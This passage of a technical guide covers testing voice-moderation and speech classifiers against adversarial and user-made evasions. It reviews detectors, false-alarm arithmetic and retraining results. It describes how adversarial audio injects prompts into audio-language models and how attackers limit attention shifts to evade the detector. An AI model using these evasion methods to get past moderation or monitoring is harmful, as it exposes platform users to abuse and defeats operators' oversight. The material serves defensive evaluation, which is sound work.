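which is 0 when one option has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. It then combines the values from all the moments into one score for the clip. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the scores of clean clips and flags any clip that would be unlikely under that curve. Another version trains a small neural network on 80 clean and 80 attacked clips.

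The table shows the average AUC over the seven recognisers.

| Clips to separate | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock, bell curve | DistriBlock, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner from clean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Carlini and Wagner from noisy | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| PGD from clean | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Genetic algorithm from clean | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
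| Kenansville from clean | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

All four detectors work well against attacks that plant a target phrase, but less well against attacks that have no target phrase and only need to cause mistakes. A detector with an AUC of 0.87 can still raise many false alarms. Pizarro and colleagues aimed for thresholds at which a detector wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean clips and caught at least half the attacks. For the three attacks without a target phrase, the bell-curve version wrongly flagged 49% of clean clips on average, and the network 15%.

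An adaptive attack reduced DistriBlock's accuracy to roughly chance, but it made the perturbations much louder. They had averaged 31 to 54 decibels below the recording's peak, depending on the recogniser, and were now only 5 to 18 decibels below it. A check like WaveGuard's, which filtered the clip and compared transcripts, then correctly classified 88% to 97% of the clips. The attack had been adapted only to DistriBlock, so the result doesn't show how well the two checks would withstand an attack on both.

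A detector can also examine the activations inside the network. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, proceed in four steps:

1. Run several hundred clean clips through the model and record the activation of every node in one layer.
2. Run the suspect clip through the model. For each node, find the share of clean clips with an activation at least as high. This share is the node's *p*-value.
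3. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
4. Find the number of nodes *k* that gives the highest value of *k* · ln(1/*p*₍ₖ₎), where *p*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th smallest *p*-value. That value is the clip's score.

A clip gets a high score if unusually many nodes are more active than normal. The method needs no examples of attacks, but the result depends heavily on the layer. On one collection, the best layer of DeepSpeech had an AUC of 0.98. Another had 0.04, which means that clean clips almost always scored higher than attacked ones at that layer. On Google's Lingvo recogniser, the best layer reached only 0.755. A tester would have to choose the layer using one set of attacks and measure its performance on another. Akinwande and colleagues discuss how an adaptive attack might work but didn't run one.

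*Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) combines the two approaches. Its detector adds noise to the recogniser's raw scores just before they become text, leaving the recording intact, and checks whether the transcript changes.

### Detectors on audio-language models

Most of this work concerns speech recognisers and doesn't carry over easily to audio-language models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested several detectors on adversarial clips whose perturbations resembled natural reverberation.

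The researchers had to modify WaveGuard because these models write free-form answers that can't be compared letter by letter. Their version measures how much the model's raw output scores shift when the clip is altered. Its AUC was below 0.6 with each of four alterations. They suggest that the alterations failed to remove the reverberation-like changes and that the output scores are too unstable to be useful.

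Hiding part of the audio from the model and measuring the same shift worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. Asking the model to check whether its own answer matched the user's request caught only 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms.

The best detector used attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the answer. In attacked clips, the model shifted an unusually large share of its attention from the user's instructions to the audio. A simple classifier trained on this difference caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its flags were correct. When the attacker limited this shift, the detector caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

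An operator who uses such a model for moderation always sends the same prompt, which might make unusual attention easier to spot. But the detector needs access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents the model from a supplier can't use it.

### Computed, or only fragile?

All of these detectors treat instability or uncertainty as a sign of optimisation. The experiments mostly compare attacked clips with clean or noisy ones, many of which the model got right. A tester with a failed clip has a harder problem, because they must distinguish optimised clips from other clips that the model also got wrong.

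Rajaratnam and colleagues' percentages are consistent with their detector wrongly flagging 57 of 900 natural clips. The classifier had mislabelled 34 of those 57, and about 96 of the 900 altogether. The detector therefore flagged about 35% of the natural clips that the classifier got wrong, compared with 3% of those it got right. The flagged clips had not been attacked and were probably just close to the boundary between two words.

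Suppose a computed change, a drawl and a fan each lower the insult's score to 0.41 on the linear classifier from earlier. Random noise shifts the raw score by an amount that depends on the noise and the classifier's weights, not on how the clip came to score 0.41. The same share of noisy copies will therefore cross back over the threshold in all three cases, so a noise test can't tell them apart. Filtering can work better if the computed change lies at frequencies where speech has little energy, but the same filter may also remove some of the fan noise and raise that clip's score.

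DistriBlock's results with Kenansville suggest the same problem. Kenansville involves hardly any optimisation, since it adjusts a single threshold, yet both versions of DistriBlock detected it more reliably than PGD, which adjusts every sample. The detectors seem to react to badly degraded speech in general, in which case heavy noise reduction on a phone might trigger them just as easily.

DistriBlock comes closest to a direct test by comparing attacks with noisy speech. The added noise and echo caused transcription mistakes in 30% to 72% of the noisy sentences, depending on the recogniser, and the AUC was still 0.97. This is encouraging for telling planted phrases from background noise. But Pizarro and colleagues don't report false alarms separately for the sentences the recogniser got wrong, and they made this comparison only for attacks with a target phrase.

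None of these studies reports a test on user-made evasions. Even *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which sorts clips by type of attack, has categories only for unattacked speech and known computed attacks, so a clip altered with a voice changer fits neither.

Different evasions would probably also give opposite results. If a player says "sheet" instead of a swear word, the recogniser may transcribe it correctly and with high confidence, and none of these detectors would be likely to flag it. If the player uses ring modulation, the transcript may well change with every slight alteration to the clip, and a detector that checks for such changes would wrongly report optimisation.

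A tester can measure this directly by collecting failed clips of known origin, including computed attacks, voice changers, disguised words, accents and room noise, and running the detector on each group to get a separate false alarm rate. Where possible, the groups should have similar classifier scores, so that the detector can't succeed just by picking out the clips nearest the threshold.

### How often a flag is right

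Even a good detector's flags are unreliable when computed attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 failed clips are computed attacks, and a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. It correctly flags 95 attacks and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 clips, so only about 16% of its 590 flags are correct.

The next table repeats the calculation with error rates from the experiments, still assuming that 1% of failed clips are adversarial.

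| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Speaker verification detector by Wang and colleagues | 88.8% | 11.2% | 7% |
| Rajaratnam and colleagues, rate for all natural clips | 91% | 6% | 13% |
| Rajaratnam and colleagues, rate for mislabelled natural clips | 91% | 35% | 2.5% |

The last row is the most realistic for a failed clip, although its false alarm rate comes from only 96 clips. A flag from that detector would raise the chance that a clip is adversarial from 1% to 2.5%, which is far too low to justify accusing a player of an attack. A tester could still use the flag to choose which clips to investigate first with evidence from outside the recording.

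Combining two detectors helps less if both react to fragile clips, because they will tend to raise the same false alarms. If each had the error rates in the example and they made their mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a clip would make about 78% of flags correct.

If 1% of failed clips are adversarial and the detector catches 95% of them, most flags are correct only when the false alarm rate is below about 1%. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 clips could still have a true rate of 3%, so most of WaveGuard's flags could be wrong despite its perfect scores. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failed clips that are known not to be adversarial, and the detector must flag none of them.

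## Sort the failures and report them separately

A detector's flag is weak evidence of how a failed clip came about, but testers usually have better evidence. They know how they made their own test clips, and they can play a clip to listeners, alter it again or send it to another model. Six questions sort most failures:

1. Did the classifier get the unaltered clip right?
2. Do listeners still give the altered clip its original label?
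3. How did someone make the change?
4. Does random noise of equal loudness cause the same error?
5. Does the failure recur on other models and at other settings?
6. Would users plausibly make this change?

### Decide whether the clip counts

If the classifier also misses the unaltered insult, the change didn't cause the error, and the clip belongs in the ordinary accuracy figures. An earlier correct answer on the original doesn't prove that the change caused a later miss, because commercial services may update their models without notice. A service that caught an insult in March may miss the same clip in June. Testers should send the original and the altered clip on the same day, and save both scores if the service provides them.

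When a user's clip has no original, the tester has to record a plain version for comparison. That recording will also differ in voice, microphone and delivery. If the classifier catches the plain version, the disguise probably caused the miss, but one of those other differences might have caused it instead.

The next check is whether listeners still hear abuse. Wang and colleagues checked this for MTAM, their framework for testing voice moderation. They generated 22,071 altered clips, drew 2,000 at random and paired each with its original. Three annotators heard the clips one at a time in shuffled order, without the matching version, and scored them from 1 to 5. The last column below is calculated from the average scores. Each score of 3 or lower is at least two points below the maximum, so the average limits how many such scores there can be.

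| Rating | Average | Largest possible share of scores at 3 or below |
|---|---|---|
| The clip is toxic | 4.91 | 4.5% |
| The clip is recognisable | 4.29 | 35.5% |
| Real users alter clips this way | 4.07 | 46.5% |

The toxicity score is strong evidence that most of the clips stayed harmful. Many clips could still have been poor on the other two measures. The team meant the study to guard against unrealistic test cases, but the paper reports only averages and doesn't mention removing any clip for a low score. Even the 4.5% of clips that sounded harmless could make up about 13.5% of the misses, if a third of the altered clips were misses and all the harmless-sounding ones were among them.

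The annotators' agreement was 0.83 on Randolph's kappa, which is

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

where *P* is how often two annotators agree and *k* is the number of possible answers. With five answers, 0.83 means that they agreed about 86% of the time. That sounds impressive, but this measure assumes that people who guess choose all five answers equally often. Suppose each annotator gave a 5 to a random 93% of clips and a 4 to the rest, without listening. They would agree 87% of the time and get a kappa of 0.84. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the annotators could tell good clips from bad. A tester can check that by mixing in some harmless clips and some ruined ones.

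Kurita and colleagues took more care over which versions each person saw when they tested disguised written comments. Ten people gave 800 ratings of 200 comments, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment. The original got a higher toxicity rating than the disguised version 14% of the time, and the team found no significant difference overall. However, half of the comments were harmless to begin with, so their ratings could hardly fall, and the test could have missed a real drop among the toxic ones.

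### Find out how someone made the change

For each of their own clips, testers should record which tool made the change and whether anyone used the classifier's responses to choose that change. Raising the pitch is an everyday transformation, but if a program tried 200 pitch settings and kept the one with the lowest score, the result shows what a search can find and overstates the error rate for a player who picks a setting at random.

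The finished clip may not reveal that a search produced it. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started from 5,002 Chinese messages that had got past moderation and that users later reported. A language model rewrote them with tricks that people use, such as sound-alike words and split characters. After each round, the program checked which rewrites the moderation model had caught and revised its strategy. After 12 rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewrites got past seven leading language models and were still readable, according to an automatic judge. A tester who had only the text would probably assume that users wrote these messages, since a person could have typed any of them.

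Clips from outside may have no record at all. Apruzzese and colleagues faced this problem with phishing pages. A commercial detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in one month. The team looked through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions, then studied those closely. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name, blurring its logo and cropping the image. The detector was uncertain about the other pages for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that it hadn't seen in training.

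The team thinks the attackers devised these tricks without using gradients, but concedes that proving a sample's origin is "extremely difficult today". Being certain would require asking the attacker. Testers of audio classifiers should likewise keep a category for clips of unknown origin, and avoid moving a clip out of it just because the change sounds like one a user would make.

### Compare with noise, other models and other settings

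To find out whether the form of a change matters or only its loudness, the tester makes perhaps 100 copies of the original clip and adds different random noise to each, at the same power as the change. If many of the noisy copies also fail, the clip was close to the threshold and almost any disturbance would have caused a failure. If none fail, the form of the change probably matters.

An echo or a drawl can defeat a classifier that copes well with noise, so a change that does far more damage than noise is not necessarily a computed one.

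In a more specific comparison, the tester shifts the added sound by a fraction of a second relative to the speech, which preserves its loudness and mix of frequencies. Noise from a steady fan should do about as much damage as before, but a computed change often does much less, like the shifted perturbation described earlier. The comparison can still mislead, because a door slam that covers the key word also does less damage a moment later, and a computed change may have been designed to survive delays.

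Neither comparison works for changes of pitch or speed, which add no separate sound, so the tester should try neighbouring settings instead. If the classifier fails on a clip when the pitch is raised by two semitones, and also at one and a half and two and a half, users will probably come across the failure. If it fails only at two, few users will, at least until someone shares the setting.

When several models fail on a clip, the tester should first play it to more listeners, because people may no longer be able to make out the words. If listeners can still understand it, the models probably share a weakness. The clip could still be a computed attack, since a program can optimise against several models at once. Two services may also use the same speech recogniser, in which case their failures are hardly independent.

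If only one model fails, the cause may be its training, the way it reads audio files or an attack computed against it. Computed attacks are often weaker when the attacker has to guess how the target works. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) cites a test in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the system, but at most 33% of the time when that knowledge was imperfect.

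### Judge plausibility and assign an origin

Users are more likely to alter their audio in a particular way if a common tool can do it live and other players can still understand the result. Voice changers meet both conditions. A perturbation computed from a complete recording doesn't work live, although someone could use it in an uploaded clip.

Some computed changes can't occur in any recording. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) separates attacks that alter real network traffic from attacks that alter only the numbers a detector calculates from it. Editing a spectrogram directly is the audio equivalent of the second kind. The tester should turn the edited spectrogram back into sound, save it and run the classifier again on the saved file before counting the failure.

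MTAM's realism score of 4.07 reflects three people's judgement of plausibility and doesn't measure how often users make a change. A trick that one player in 10,000 uses could score 5, while a muffled microphone might affect one player in ten and still score 1, because hardly anyone muffles a microphone to get past moderation. The annotators answered a question about evasion, so discarding low-scoring clips would also discard much of the unintended variation.

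With these answers, the tester can put each clip in one category:

| What the tester knows | Where to report it |
|---|---|
| The classifier also missed the original | Ordinary errors |
| Listeners no longer give the original label | Invalid clips |
| A program computed the change against a model | Adversarial examples |
| A program chose among ordinary effects, using the classifier's responses | Everyday transformations found by search |
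| Someone disguised the speech, and there is evidence of intent | User-made evasion |
| A room, device, accent or connection caused the change, with no sign of intent | Unintended variation |
| Nobody knows how the change came about | Unknown origin |

Clips in which the tester imitates a user's trick belong with user-made evasion, provided the tester marks them as imitations. Results for noise, other models and other settings go beside each clip to help developers find the cause of the failure, but they don't show where the change came from.

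### A worked tally

Suppose a tester has 500 toxic clips. The classifier misses 60 of them before any change, which leaves 440 seed clips. The tester applies one change to all 500, and the classifier misses the original 60 again, along with 110 of the altered seeds. Listeners then reject 30 of the 440 altered seeds because they no longer sound toxic or intelligible. The classifier had missed 20 of those 30.

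| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All misses | (60 + 110) / 500 | 34% |
| New misses among the seeds | 110 / 440 | 25% |
| Valid new misses among the valid clips | (110 − 20) / (440 − 30) | 22% |

All three figures are correct, but only the 22% measures what the change does to speech that listeners still consider abusive. The 34% is useful to an operator who wants to know how much abuse gets through, but a tester who published it as the effect of the change would wrongly attribute to the change 60 misses that happened without it.

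The 22% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way if the 410 valid clips are independent, but clips in a test like this often aren't. If the 410 consisted of 41 sentences, each in ten synthetic voices, and all ten versions of a sentence passed or failed together, the margin would be nearly 13 points. Adding sentences would then narrow the margin more than adding voices.

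The tester can get a good estimate by having listeners hear only the 110 misses, a quarter of the 440 clips. They will find the 20 invalid misses, and the tester will calculate 90/420, or 21.4%. This is close to the 22% that hearing every clip would give, because the ten invalid clips that remain affect only the denominator.

Jian and colleagues instead keep invalid cases in the total, counting a rewrite that loses its harmful meaning as a failed attempt. The same rule here would give 90/440, or 20.5%. That is the chance that an evasion attempt works, including attempts that garble the message, whereas 22% is the chance that the classifier misses a message people can still understand. Either is reasonable if the report states which one it uses.

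Their score depends on the automatic judge. When people checked the judge's decisions, they agreed with 83.8% of those that accepted a rewrite as still harmful. If that rate held throughout, only about 67 points of the 80.3% would be genuine successes. The team still calls the score conservative, because the judge's most common mistake was to reject rewrites that people found harmful. Checking only the accepted rewrites can't show which kind of mistake matters more, so a tester who uses an automatic judge should check samples of both the accepted and the rejected clips.

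### MTAM against the attack algorithms

Wang and colleagues also compared MTAM's effects with those of four attack algorithms on two research models, one English and one Chinese. FGSM and PGD use the model's gradients. The boundary attack needs only the model's output labels, and ZOO estimates the gradient from changes in the model's scores.

| Method | English error rate | Chinese error rate | Queries per clip |
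|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90.5% | 88.5% | 10 |
| FGSM | 79.1% | 85.6% | 4 |
| MTAM | 57.2% | 41.4% | 1 |
| Boundary attack | 35.0% | 29.9% | 10 |
| ZOO | 10.5% | 25.3% | 24.8 |

The team concludes that MTAM does better than gradient-free attacks and worse than gradient-based ones. The experiment supports neither conclusion well, because the methods worked under very different conditions.

The gradient attacks could change the audio by up to 0.1. The paper doesn't give the unit, but if 0.1 means a tenth of full scale, the changes could be loud. At that limit, FGSM would move every sample by 3,277 on the 16-bit scale. If a clip peaked at 14,800 and its average power was 15 decibels below that peak, which is plausible for speech, the added noise would have more power than the voice. The team believed that changes within this limit wouldn't affect human recognition, but its listener study covered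 only MTAM's clips. If listeners rejected 40% of PGD's misses, the valid ones would be 54% of all the English clips, slightly below MTAM's unchecked figure.

PGD's result is also surprisingly low. With access to the gradients and such a generous limit on changes to the audio, it should perhaps have succeeded on nearly every clip. Ten steps may have been too few, or the search may have had a fault.

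The attacks without gradients had even less chance to work. ZOO raises and lowers one sample at a time to see how the score changes, which takes two queries per sample. With 24.8 queries, it can test about 12 of the 16,000 samples in one second of speech. The boundary attack normally starts from a heavily altered clip that the classifier already gets wrong, and moves it towards the original in small steps that preserve the error. With only ten steps, the clip probably stays close to where it started. For this attack, it is more natural to report how loud the remaining change is than how often the attack succeeds.

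MTAM's figures are also uncertain. In the full results, the English model's average works out to 31% for insults and 52% for sexual content, both below the 57.2%. The count of one query also excludes the work of choosing the effects and tuning their strength. But a tester who used only bass boost would have fooled this model on at least 97% of clips, more than PGD did.

Counting queries is a poor way to measure effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a contest in which four teams each got ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-placed entrant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners used about half as many queries but, if everyone worked throughout, about seven times as much working time.

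A fairer comparison would start every method from the same seed clips, give each method the same amount of time, and have listeners judge all the results in one shuffled session.

### How much should each kind count?

An average over all the test clips depends on how many of each kind the tester happened to make. For an operator, the useful weight is how often each kind of change occurs in real use, multiplied by the harm that a miss does. The frequencies and error rates in this example are invented:

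| Change | Abusive clips a day | Valid error rate | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| Voice changer | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Computed perturbation | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

The plain average of the three error rates is 45%, but the classifier misses only about 7% of these clips. Noise causes the most misses today, despite having the lowest error rate. If players learned that the voice changer worked and used it four times as often, it would cause 320 misses a day and become the largest source of misses.

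Raff and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide when a more robust model is worth having. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

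*z* = *pA*

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the operator can give up 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If attacks make up only 0.01% of inputs, the allowance falls to less than a hundredth of a point. If a successful attack did ten times the harm of an ordinary error, the allowance with 1% attacks would rise to about 8.7 points.

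Nobody knows *p* for computed attacks on voice moderation. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of decisions, which puts an upper bound on *p*. Suppose reviewers listen to 3,000 random clips and find six missed insults that they can't explain. Even if all six were computed attacks, successful attacks would probably make up no more than about 0.4% of clips. Reviewers only have to notice abuse that the classifier missed, without recognising it as an attack.

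### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The main argument for giving computed failures little weight is that people have rarely seen one in use. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also describe how Facebook checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and suspicious activity before any model judges the content of a post. Someone whose post disappears can't tell which check caught it, so they learn little about how to alter the next one.

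*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeated queries can reveal an attacker. On a small image classifier, an attack that didn't use gradients needed about 63 queries on average. A monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 caught 76 of 100 such attacks before they succeeded. Attackers could avoid detection by mixing in enough harmless queries, but this made each attack slower and more expensive.

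The phishing evidence could miss strong computed attacks, however, because the team looked at pages that the detector was unsure about. A strong attack could make the detector confidently wrong, and the page would then never have reached the queue. On a poster about the same research, Apruzzese and colleagues allow that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

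Researchers who favour worst-case tests reply that current attackers are a poor guide to future ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet, and shows how to get past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Attackers with a cheap tool may later be able to find a weakness that now takes expert knowledge to find.

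In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) accept that attackers usually have easier options than a computed attack, but describe a working email service where one was a practical way to get malware through. The operator had published one of its models, so the researchers could compute the attack on their own copy. They worked with the operator, which has since deployed a defence. The case does not show that criminals had used the attack.

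The results for written moderation also show that searching for disguises has become easier. A language model with feedback from the moderation system can try far more of them than a human player would, and it needs no gradients. But these easier methods may not find the same weaknesses as PGD. In the speech benchmark described earlier, the recogniser that withstood computed attacks best did worst in white noise, so a good worst-case score may be a poor guide to performance on voice changers or accents.

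The importance of computed failures therefore depends on what outsiders can access. If they receive no scores and only occasionally learn that something was blocked, they would struggle to search for such failures, and the operator can reasonably deal with noise and common disguises first. But if the classifier is published, as Roblox's is, anyone can attack a private copy without querying the service, and monitoring won't detect it. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models, but make an exception where attackers can study the model itself. An operator whose model is public should fix serious computed failures even if an audit has never found one in use.

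## Retrain the classifier and test it again

After sorting the failures, developers can try to fix them. The best fix depends on what caused the failures, and any fix can make the classifier worse at ordinary speech.

| Repair | What developers do | Failures it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on altered clips | Add correctly labelled clips with known changes to the training data | Voice changers, disguised words, everyday processing, noise, accents |
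| Adversarial training | Compute new attacks on the model throughout its training | Computed attacks like those used in training |
| Removing inaudible sound | Filter out what people can't hear, and train on the result | Computed attacks that have to go unnoticed |
| Cleaning the input | Denoise or rebuild each recording before classifying it | Faint added sound |

### Training on the failures

Wang and colleagues used MTAM's altered clips to retrain Roblox's open voice-safety model. For most changes, they made 100 insulting, 100 sexual and 100 harmless clips, then used a fifth for training and another fifth for testing. Most of their results therefore seem to be based on 20 clips each, with 40 for pitch and 60 for sound-alike words and accents. The table shows the rates before and after retraining for half of the 12 changes.

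| Change | Insults missed | Sexual clips missed | Harmless clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass boost | 100% → 40% | 100% → 5% | 0% → 0% |
| Ring modulation | 95% → 5% | 100% → 15% | 5% → 10% |
| Sound-alike words and accents | 95% → 11.7% | 41.7% → 1.7% | 1.7% → 6.7% |
| Pitch | 60% → 7.5% | 77.5% → 2.5% | 0% → 7.5% |
| Speed | 25% → 0% | 50% → 5% | 0% → 0% |
| Compression | 20% → 0% | 35% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

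The average share of clips missed across all 12 changes fell from 50% to 7% for insults and from 63% to 7% for sexual content. That is a big improvement, but the team overstates it. They call the error rate nearly zero in the abstract and write in the results section that the retrained model is never fooled, yet only 6 of the 24 miss rates are zero. Even a miss rate of zero is weak evidence with 20 clips, because a model that misses 14% of such clips would still catch all 20 about one time in 20. The 40% miss rate for bass-boosted insults is 8 clips out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 64%.

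The miss rates before retraining also look too high for the mildest changes. The original model missed 20% of insults and 35% of sexual clips when the clips were compressed, and the same shares when the voice was moved to one side. In the team's earlier test, which used only clips that the model caught unaltered, these two changes caused almost no misses. The most likely explanation is that the retraining test included clips the model already missed unaltered, though the paper doesn't confirm this. If so, speed changes caused only about 5 percentage points of the 25% miss rate for insults, and part of the improvement came from correcting errors the model already made on unaltered clips.

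The training data included every type of change used in the test, so the results don't show how the model would handle a new one. The paper doesn't report whether the team kept all versions of a sentence on the same side of the train-test split. If they didn't, the model may have trained on a sentence with an echo and then been tested on the same sentence with a bass boost.

Across all the changes, false alarms rose from about 4 to about 12 of 300 harmless clips. Chance could explain some of the increase. The retraining data may also have taught the model to flag speech more readily, because two thirds of the clips were abusive, far more than in ordinary chat. The model may have caught some of the extra abuse only because it was flagging more clips overall. For a fair comparison, the team would have needed to set both models' thresholds to give the same false alarm rate.

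Resemble AI repeats this process with Proteus, its search for damaging chains of everyday processing. Müller and colleagues take the chains that moved the detector's score furthest, add them to its training data, and retrain it. They then run the search again to check whether the old chains still work and to look for new ones. They apply each chain to both genuine and synthetic speech, which should keep the detector from treating the processing as a sign of a fake.

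The paper gives no before-and-after figures for this cycle, so it is unclear whether each round leaves fewer weaknesses or only replaces old ones with new ones. Repeating the search with the same 35 types of transformation also can't show how well the detector performs on other types.

### Training against computed attacks

A fixed set of adversarial examples goes out of date as soon as the model changes. Adversarial training avoids this by computing new ones at every step. If θ stands for the model's weights, the aim is to

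minimise over θ the average over clips of max *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), with δ inside the permitted limit

PGD or a similar search approximates the maximum loss, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered clips. Du and colleagues proposed this for audio classifiers in 2019 and ran a preliminary evaluation. Chen and colleagues tested it more thoroughly on a network that recognises 251 speakers, using ten PGD steps per clip during training.

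| Test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 99.06% | 95.67% |
| FGSM | 19.61% | 75.20% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 53.83% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 0% |
| Kenansville | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The Carlini and Wagner attack has no fixed limit on loudness, so it still succeeded every time, but its changes became about 19 decibels louder. Training didn't protect against Kenansville, which removes faint parts of the speech and isn't much like PGD. When the team added Kenansville's clips to the training data, the network was still just as vulnerable to Kenansville and became much worse at ordinary speech.

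Adversarial training raised the network's error rate on unaltered speech from 0.94% to 4.33%. If every attack is a 100-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall only when attacks exceed about 6% of inputs (3.39/(53.83 + 3.39)). Few operators are likely to face that many, but the network would be worth using at a lower attack rate if successful attacks did more harm than errors on unaltered speech.

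Even among computed attacks, training against one kind can fail to protect against another. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, Alavi (2026) studied Malafide, an attack that computes one short filter that changes the balance of frequencies and applies it to every fake recording. Alavi trained a detector with eight filters, which the program kept adjusting to fool the current version of the detector. The table gives equal error rates (lower is better) on real-world recordings, averaged over five training runs.

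| Training | No attack | Filter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| With random filters | 13.2% | 36.7% |
| With worst-case filters | 13.1% | 27.8% |
| With worst-case added noise | 11.5% | 44.9% |

Training with random filters hardly helped against the attack, and training against added noise made the detector more vulnerable to filters. Alavi tried only one untuned version of the noise training, so a better version might do less harm. There is stronger evidence that training with worst-case filters works better than training with random ones. A first preregistered study found no advantage, but a second, with ten training runs for each method, found one of 8 percentage points.

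A much simpler change, selecting a different version of the trained model, worked about as well. Training produces a new version after each pass through the data, and developers usually keep the one that does best on familiar kinds of fake speech. In a smaller follow-up, Alavi instead chose the version that did best on fakes from generators absent from the training data. This reduced the standard detector's error rate under attack from 47.4% to 18.3%, compared with 19.5% for the detector trained on worst-case filters. The standard detector also made half as many errors as the filter-trained one on unattacked speech. Developers should probably try this selection rule before any adversarial training.

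### Repairing one part of a system

Retraining a large audio-language model is expensive, so some researchers repair only one component. Zhang and colleagues built ROSETok, published in November 2026, to replace the component that converts speech into units for a language model. They first trained it on about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added. It learned to rebuild the clean recording and to keep its internal representation close to the one Whisper produces for clean speech. They then trained it further on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack, T-SemAttack.

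The table compares ROSETok with StableToken on the spoken-command test described earlier.

| Component | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken, an earlier noise-resistant design | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, noise training only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, noise and attack training | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

Training on attacked clips raised the score under attack by 15.5 points and lowered the score in random noise by 3.6. However, the team tested with the same attack it had used in training, and had computed that attack on other speech encoders. The score of 77.9 therefore reflects an attacker who doesn't know that ROSETok is in use. An attack computed on ROSETok itself would probably lower the score further.

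*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) leaves the audio-language model unchanged and trains eight vectors that work like extra words in the prompt, placed between the audio and the question. The model first answers a multiple-choice question about a clean recording. Training then adjusts the vectors so that the model gives the same answer when the recording has noise, gaps or an added voice speaking a wrong answer. If the recording is silent or almost entirely noise, the model should reply that it can't determine the answer.

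On one set of questions, the added voice cut the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Omni from 66% to 30%. With the learned prompt, accuracy was 75% on clean audio and 68% with the voice. As accuracy on clean audio rose, refusals fell from 16% of questions to none.

Results were mixed for reverberation, which the training had left out. The learned prompt made answers more consistent in seven of nine combinations of model and question set, and less consistent, by up to 4.2 percentage points, in the other two. On the question set above, reverberation lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 9.0 points with the prompt and 8.5 without it.

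The team didn't test the method on moderation. An operator who used it there would need a rule for clips that the model declines to judge. If the operator treated those clips as harmless, players would have a reason to make their abuse harder to hear.

### Removing sound that people can't hear

*Dompteur* describes a version of the Kaldi speech recogniser that ignores inaudible sound. Masked attacks hide their changes there, so the aim is to force attackers to make changes that people can hear. A filter keeps the sound at time *t* and frequency *f* only if its level satisfies

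*S*(*t*, *f*) > *H*(*t*, *f*) + Φ

where *H* is the level below which a listener wouldn't hear it, and Φ is an extra margin in decibels. A second filter removes everything below 200 hertz and above 7,000 hertz. The team then trained the recogniser from scratch on the filtered speech.

To test it, they gave an adaptive attack full access to the recogniser and both filters. The attack tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". For each recording, the team kept the quietest successful change found by four versions of the search.

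| System | Successes out of 50 | Average SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

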